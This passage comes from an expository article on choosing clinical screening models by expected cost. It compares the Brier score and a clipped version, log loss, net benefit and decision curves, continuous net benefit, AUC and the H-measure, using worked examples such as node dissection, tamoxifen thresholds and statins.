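The two-group model costs less for ratios from 9 to about 42, because flagging its high-risk group finds 150 cases with 850 false alarms, while flagging groups A–C in the five-group model finds 140 cases with 860 false alarms. From 1.5 to 9, the five-group model costs less because it can flag smaller groups at higher risk. From about 42 to 499, it costs less because it can also flag group D, which leaves only 15 missed cases. The costs are equal below 1.5, where both models flag no one, and above 499, where both flag everyone.

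A programme that puts R anywhere between 9 and 42 should therefore choose the two-group model, even though the usual summary measures all favour the five-group model. The five-group model has an AUC of 0.897, against 0.832 for the two-group model, and a Brier score of 0.0170, against 0.0177 (lower is better).

### The Brier score as an average cost

The Brier score is the mean squared error of the scores, with the outcome coded as 1 for disease and 0 for no disease. In group A, the 40 people with the disease each contribute (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36, and the 60 healthy people each contribute 0.4², or 0.16, for a total of 24. The total for all five groups is 170.4, and dividing by 10,000 gives a Brier score of 0.0170.

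*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* explains that the expected Brier score is lowest only when every prediction equals the true probability. This makes the score a good check on the probabilities themselves. It is less suitable for choosing a screening model because it averages over the full range of cost ratios. The score equals the area under the Brier curve, which gives every value of c from 0 to 1 the same weight.

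Giving every value of c equal weight gives different cost ratios very unequal weight. Half of the axis covers ratios below 1, where a false alarm is worse than a missed case. The next table shows where the difference between the two Brier scores comes from.

| Cost ratio R | Share of the c axis | Model with lower cost | Contribution to its lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | 60% | Equal | 0 |
| 1.5–9 | 30% | Five-group | 0.00075 |
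| 9–42 | 7.7% | Two-group | 0.00013 |
| 42–499 | 2.1% | Five-group | 0.00006 |
| Above 499 | 0.2% | Equal | 0 |

Nearly all of the five-group model's lead comes from ratios between 1.5 and 9. A committee that was sure R lay between 9 and 42 could ignore that range.

Flores and colleagues show that log loss, which developers often use when training models, instead averages cost evenly over the logarithm of the cost ratio, so the range from 10 to 20 counts as much as the range from 100 to 200. Log loss is also lower for the five-group model (0.0686 versus 0.0732), but the difference comes mainly from ratios above 42. The two measures agree for different reasons, and neither reason is relevant to a programme with a ratio of 19.

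### The objection from medicine

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, tested the Brier score on cases where the right answer was clear. In one, surgeons want to know whether a cancer has spread to nearby lymph nodes, as it has in 20% of patients. Removing the nodes is fairly harmless, but leaving diseased ones behind leads to a recurrence. The surgeons can use a test with 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity or one with 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

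The sensitive test is clearly preferable here. At a threshold of 5%, its net benefit is 0.169, against 0.098 for the specific test. But the Brier score, where lower is better, favours the specific test, at 0.14 against 0.41, if a positive result counts as a prediction of 1 and a negative result as 0. Using the actual risk after each result as the prediction narrows the gap to 0.117 against 0.139 but doesn't reverse it.

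This is because the two tests' cost lines cross at a threshold of 20%, where both have a net benefit of 0.090. The sensitive test is better at every threshold below that, that is, whenever a missed case is more than four times as bad as a needless operation. But those thresholds make up only a fifth of the axis.

Other comparisons by Brier score were wrong in the same way. Removing the nodes from every patient scored 0.80 and removing them from nobody scored better, at 0.20, although the second policy leaves every diseased node in place. A model that overestimated risk scored worse than one that underestimated it (0.171 against 0.154), although overestimating did less harm at a threshold of 5%.

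Assel and colleagues object that when a disease is rare but serious, the score tends to reward specificity even though sensitivity matters more. Flores and colleagues restate the objection, saying that the score averages over cost ratios no clinician would consider plausible. Their version is more useful because it suggests a remedy. Assel and colleagues had already allowed that a variant of the score with unequal penalties might work well, and they did not object to using the ordinary score early in model development.

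### Averaging over a plausible interval

The remedy is to average only over thresholds between a lower limit a and an upper limit b, which clinicians can supply in the same way as for a decision curve. Flores and colleagues found a formula that does this without drawing the curve:

clipped score = [mean of (y − clip(s))² − mean of (y − clip(y))²] / (b − a)

Here s is a person's score and y is the outcome, 1 or 0. Clipping raises any value below a to a and lowers any value above b to b. The second mean is the score a perfect model would still get after clipping, so subtracting it gives perfect predictions a score of zero. If a is 0 and b is 1, clipping changes nothing and the formula gives the ordinary Brier score.

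For the committee that put R between 9 and 19, t lies between 5% and 10%. Limiting the five-group model's scores to this range lowers groups A and B to 10%, raises D and E to 5%, and leaves C at 8%. The squared differences between these scores and the outcomes add up to 198.3 for the 10,000 people, which is 11.8 more than the 186.5 for a perfect model. Dividing 11.8 by 10,000 and by the interval's width of 0.05 gives 0.0236. The same steps give 0.0220 for the two-group model, about 7% lower. The two-group model is therefore better over the committee's range, although its full Brier score is worse.

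Averaging the height of the Brier curve directly over the same interval also gives 0.0236, with costs that add up to 2. The theorem in the paper describes the formula as the average "regret", which uses costs that add up to 1, so the answer should be 0.0118. The theorem is therefore missing a factor of 2 that appears in the last line of its proof. The error doesn't affect which model ranks higher, but anyone converting the score into missed cases would get twice the true number.

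The result depends on the limits of the threshold range. If the committee widened its range to thresholds from 5% to 20%, the five-group model would again have the lower average expected cost, at 0.0265 compared with 0.0283. When two curves cross inside or near the interval, a report should show the curves as well as the average, so readers who prefer other limits can see how the result would change.

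Errors outside the interval also don't affect the clipped score. A model could predict 80% instead of 40% for group A and keep the same clipped score, since both values are clipped to 10%. Ignoring such errors is reasonable while the range holds, but a programme that later revised its range would have to test the model again.

Flores and colleagues reran the simulation by Assel and colleagues with a million patients and averaged over thresholds from 5% to 20%. The sensitive test now did better, scoring 0.12 against 0.18 (lower is better). The eight options ranked in the same order as they did by net benefit at 5%, except that treating everyone dropped below the specific test because it has no net benefit at 20%.

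In the rerun, the model labelled "well calibrated" has a worse score than the one labelled "underestimating risk", both overall and within the interval. That should not happen with a million patients when both models rank them identically, so the simulated risks or the labels are probably wrong. The comparison between the two tests does not depend on either.

### Thresholds for tamoxifen

The drug tamoxifen lowers the risk of breast cancer, but experts disagree about how high a woman's risk should be before she takes it. Flores and colleagues cite an older standard of 1.66%, a current American recommendation of 3%, and a figure of 2% that often appears in the literature. These thresholds correspond to cost ratios between 32 and 59.

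The comparison covered four models, using data from an American breast screening consortium. Two were logistic regressions, one with breast density and one without. The other two used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and one of these was adjusted during training for a threshold of 2%.

| Model | AUC | Brier score | Clipped score, 1.66–3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without density | 0.601 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
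| Logistic regression with density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost adjusted for 2% | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.000545 |

The adjusted model has by far the worst Brier score but the best score within the interval, 18% lower than the other models' scores. Moderate changes to the interval's limits don't alter this. As the interval widens towards the whole axis, the adjusted model drops to last place because of its high cost at the larger thresholds.

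The example shows that the choice of interval can reverse a ranking, but it doesn't show that the adjusted model is better at identifying women at risk. The clipped scores are so small that they are probably totals over the interval, which is 0.0134 wide. Dividing by that width gives an average cost of 0.049 for the first three models and 0.041 for the adjusted one. On the same scale, giving every woman the drug would cost at most a + b, or 0.047, whatever the prevalence. The first three models therefore appear to do worse than treating everyone.

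Calibrated models would do that only by chance, so these models' scores must be wrong near these thresholds, and are most likely too low. Recalibrating the models might have closed much of the gap. The AUCs also support this, since the adjusted model ranks women slightly less well than either logistic regression.

### Why averaging net benefit gives a different answer

At any one threshold, the model with the highest net benefit also has the lowest Brier-curve loss. But averaging the two measures over a range of thresholds can favor different models, because they make different assumptions about how costs change with the threshold. As Millard and colleagues explain, a decision curve fixes the cost of a miss at 1, so a higher threshold means only that false alarms are worse. A Brier curve fixes the sum of the two costs at 2, so a higher threshold means that false alarms are worse and misses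 matter less.

| Threshold t | Decision curve: miss | Decision curve: false alarm | Brier curve: miss | Brier curve: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

In each row, the cost ratio is the same for both curves, so they agree on which model is better. The absolute costs diverge further down the table. Dividing a difference in Brier-curve loss by 2(1 − t) converts it to a difference in net benefit, so an average of net benefit gives relatively more weight to high thresholds. Compared with a threshold near zero, the weight is only about 5% greater at a threshold of 5%, but five times as great at 80%.

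A third possibility is to fix the cost of a false alarm at 1 and let the cost of a miss vary. *The continuous net benefit* uses this to show that the model with the better average can change even though the models' ranking at each threshold stays the same. As an example, the next table averages the invented models' costs per 10,000 people over thresholds from 2.5% to 15% (cost ratios from 39 to 5.7), with every threshold equally likely.

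| What stays fixed | Five-group model | Two-group model | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a miss | **132.6** | 133.0 | Missed cases |
| Sum of the two costs | 240.1 | **240.0** | Brier-curve loss |
| Cost of a false alarm | 1,576 | **1,517** | False alarms |

Averaging net benefit favours the five-group model, while averaging the Brier curve favours the two-group model. Both margins are tiny, as expected in screening, where thresholds are low and the two weightings are almost the same. Fixing the cost of a false alarm makes more difference. Relative to a threshold of 15%, a threshold of 2.5% then gets six times the weight it has in the Brier curve, and the two-group model is better by about 4%.

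### Which cost really stays fixed?

The Brier curve assumes that the costs of a false alarm and a miss have a fixed sum. Whether this holds depends on why the threshold varies. Flores and colleagues consider patients who agree about the value of survival but disagree about the side effects of treatment. In Ångström's cost model, a false alarm costs C, the cost of treatment, and a miss costs L − C, where L is the cost of untreated disease. The two add up to L, so the assumption is exactly right if only C differs between patients. Flores and colleagues also list the assumption as a limitation, since it fails if treatment is harder on healthy people than on sick ones, or if a missed case is worse for some patients than for others.

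Millard and colleagues look at cases where the threshold varies because there are two treatments. In their heart disease example, the treatments are lifestyle advice alone and lifestyle advice plus statins, and the second has a higher risk threshold because statins add expense and side effects. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the advice has a benefit of 10 units for a person who would otherwise have a heart attack, and a burden of 0.5 units in money and trouble for anyone who receives it. The cost of a miss is then 9.5, the cost of a false alarm is 0.5, and the threshold is 5%. If adding statins raises the benefit to 20 and the burden to 2, the cost of a miss becomes 18, the cost of a false alarm becomes 2, and the threshold rises to 10%.

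Neither assumption holds, because the cost of a miss has nearly doubled, from 9.5 to 18, and the sum of the costs has doubled, from 10 to 20. Millard and colleagues prove that, in general, if the burdens add up, the two costs sum to the benefit of treatment, so their sum stays fixed only if statins add no benefit.

They still think the Brier curve's costs fit better, because they expect the cost of a miss to fall when statins are added. But by their own definitions, that cost should rise whenever the extra benefit exceeds the extra burden, as it does with these numbers. The decision curve's assumption is therefore slightly closer to correct, though both curves give the decision about statins only about half the weight it should have.

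Their other pair of treatments is for osteoporosis. Teriparatide prevents fractures better than bisphosphonates but costs more, and its risk threshold is higher. The decision curve's assumption holds if the extra benefit to a patient who would have had a fracture exactly equals the extra cost. For example, if a bisphosphonate had a benefit of 10 and a burden of 0.5, and teriparatide had a benefit of 12 and a burden of 2.5, both would have a miss cost of 9.5. But the extra benefit need not equal the extra cost, and even if it did, the price of teriparatide could fall.

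In prostate screening, the threshold varies because patients differ. The Brier curve assumes that the two costs have a fixed sum, which would require every week of benefit lost with age to come with an extra week of harm from biopsies. In the earlier invented example, the sum falls from 60 weeks of healthy life (57 + 3) for a man of 55 to 28 weeks (24 + 4) for a man of 75. Of the two costs and their sum, the cost of a false alarm is the closest to constant, rising only from 3 weeks to 4.

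### The continuous net benefit

Once someone has estimated the actual costs, we don't need to assume that any of them is fixed. Suppose a programme must use one model for equal numbers of men aged 55 and 75, and that each of the two invented models performs as well at 55 as at 75. The threshold is 5% at age 55 and 14% at age 75. The table gives each model's benefit in weeks of healthy life per 10,000 men of each age. The benefit is the value of the cases found minus the harm of the false alarms.

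| Age | Five-group model | Two-group model |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 57 × 140 − 3 × 860 = 5,400 | 57 × 150 − 3 × 850 = 6,000 |
| 75 | 24 × 100 − 4 × 400 = 800 | 24 × 150 − 4 × 850 = 200 |
| Average | 3,100 | 3,100 |

The models are exactly tied. Averaging their ordinary net benefit would misleadingly favor the five-group model, with 64 cases per 10,000 against 57 for the two-group model. That average counts a case found at age 75 the same as one found at 55, although the younger man gains more than twice as much.

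*The continuous net benefit* extends this calculation to a whole range of thresholds. If TP(t) and FP(t) are true and false positives per person at threshold t, the measure is the total over all thresholds of

w(t) × [TP(t)/t − FP(t)/(1 − t)]

where the weight is w = C_FN × C_FP / (C_FN + C_FP). Dividing this weight by t gives back C_FN, and dividing it by 1 − t gives back C_FP, so the formula is simply benefit minus harm at each threshold. If the thresholds belong to different patients, one also multiplies the weight by the share of patients who have each threshold.

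The assumptions discussed above are special cases. The weight is proportional to t if the cost of a miss is fixed, to 1 − t if the cost of a false alarm is fixed, and to t(1 − t) if the sum of the two costs is fixed. When a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as in most screening programmes, w is close to C_FP, so the importance of a threshold depends mainly on how much harm a false alarm does at that threshold.

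An example in the paper shows why the thresholds alone are not enough. For half of a population, treatment makes almost no difference, and its small benefit and harm give a threshold of 10%. For the other half, treatment is a matter of life and death, and the threshold is 11%. A plain average counts both halves equally, even though only performance at 11% really matters.

The paper applies the measure to four ways of predicting heart disease in data from the Framingham Heart Study. For lifestyle advice and monitoring, a clinician helped set weights that rose towards a threshold of 10% and were negligible below 5%. The full model scored 8.3 true positives per 100 people, and a version that showed patients only as high or low risk scored 8.2. A simple checklist of risk markers and a model with fewer predictors both scored 7.3. With an unweighted average of net benefit from 5% to 10%, the model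 with fewer predictors scored 7.7 and the checklist scored 7.5.

For statins, the checklist was ahead of the small model, 6.7 to 6.5, at a single threshold of 10%. It was also ahead, 6.2 to 5.8, when patients' thresholds varied around 12% and the cost of a false alarm stayed fixed. No option beat the full model under any of these weightings, though the high-or-low version tied with it at the single threshold of 10%, where both flag the same people. The order of the small model and the checklist depended on the weights, but their confidence intervals overlap too much to show clearly which is better.

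The paper recommends using the measure alongside decision curves, not instead of them. It also warns that the result is meaningless without a reasonable account of how benefits and harms vary with the threshold. A programme that can choose the best model for each group of patients does not need an average.

### The area under the ROC curve and the H-measure

The AUC can be calculated without specifying any costs, but Hand (2009) argued in *Measuring classifier performance* that it has a serious hidden flaw. As Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) summarise the argument in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, if a model uses the best threshold for each cost ratio, its AUC corresponds to an average cost, but the weight on each ratio comes from the model's own scores. Hand compared weighting the ratios differently for each model to measuring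 one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres.

When a model's scores are calibrated, its AUC weights each value of c by the share of people whose score equals c. The invented five-group model gives 75% of people a score of 0.2%, so its AUC puts 75% of the weight on a cost ratio of 499. The two-group model gives 90% of people a score of 0.56%, which puts 90% of the weight on a ratio of 179. The two AUCs therefore measure different things, even though the cost of a missed cancer is the same whichever model a clinic uses.

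Hand's alternative, the H-measure, also assumes the best threshold at each ratio but uses the same weights for all models. The result is rescaled so that a perfect model scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. Hand suggested weights proportional to c(1 − c), which are highest where the two errors are equally bad. For screening, these are worse than the Brier score's equal weights because ratios of 9 or more get only 2.8% of the weight, compared with 10% in the Brier score. The five-group model also scores higher on the H-measure.

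*A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) recommends that researchers choose their own weights, and proposes a new default for those who don't. The new weights peak where c equals the share of the smaller class. In the invented population, this peak is at 2%, or a cost ratio of 49. That ratio is closer to screening practice, but the default has the same weakness as Youden's index, because it also takes the ratio from the prevalence.

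Flach and colleagues reply that the H-measure is a small variation on the area under a cost curve, and that its weights are no less arbitrary than equal weights. They also defend the AUC by dropping the assumption that users choose the best threshold. If a user instead takes the score of a randomly chosen person as the threshold, the average cost falls steadily as the AUC rises, with the same weights for every model. In *ROC Curves in Cost Space*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2013) get a similar result for users who set the share of people flagged equal to the cost of a missed case divided by the sum of the two costs.

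Both defences are mathematically sound, but neither describes a sensible screening programme. A random threshold ignores the costs. Under the other rule, a programme with R = 9 would flag 90% of the people it screened, however rare the disease. The AUC does not help in choosing between the two invented models at a ratio of 19, but the cost curves show that the two-group model has a 10% lower expected cost.
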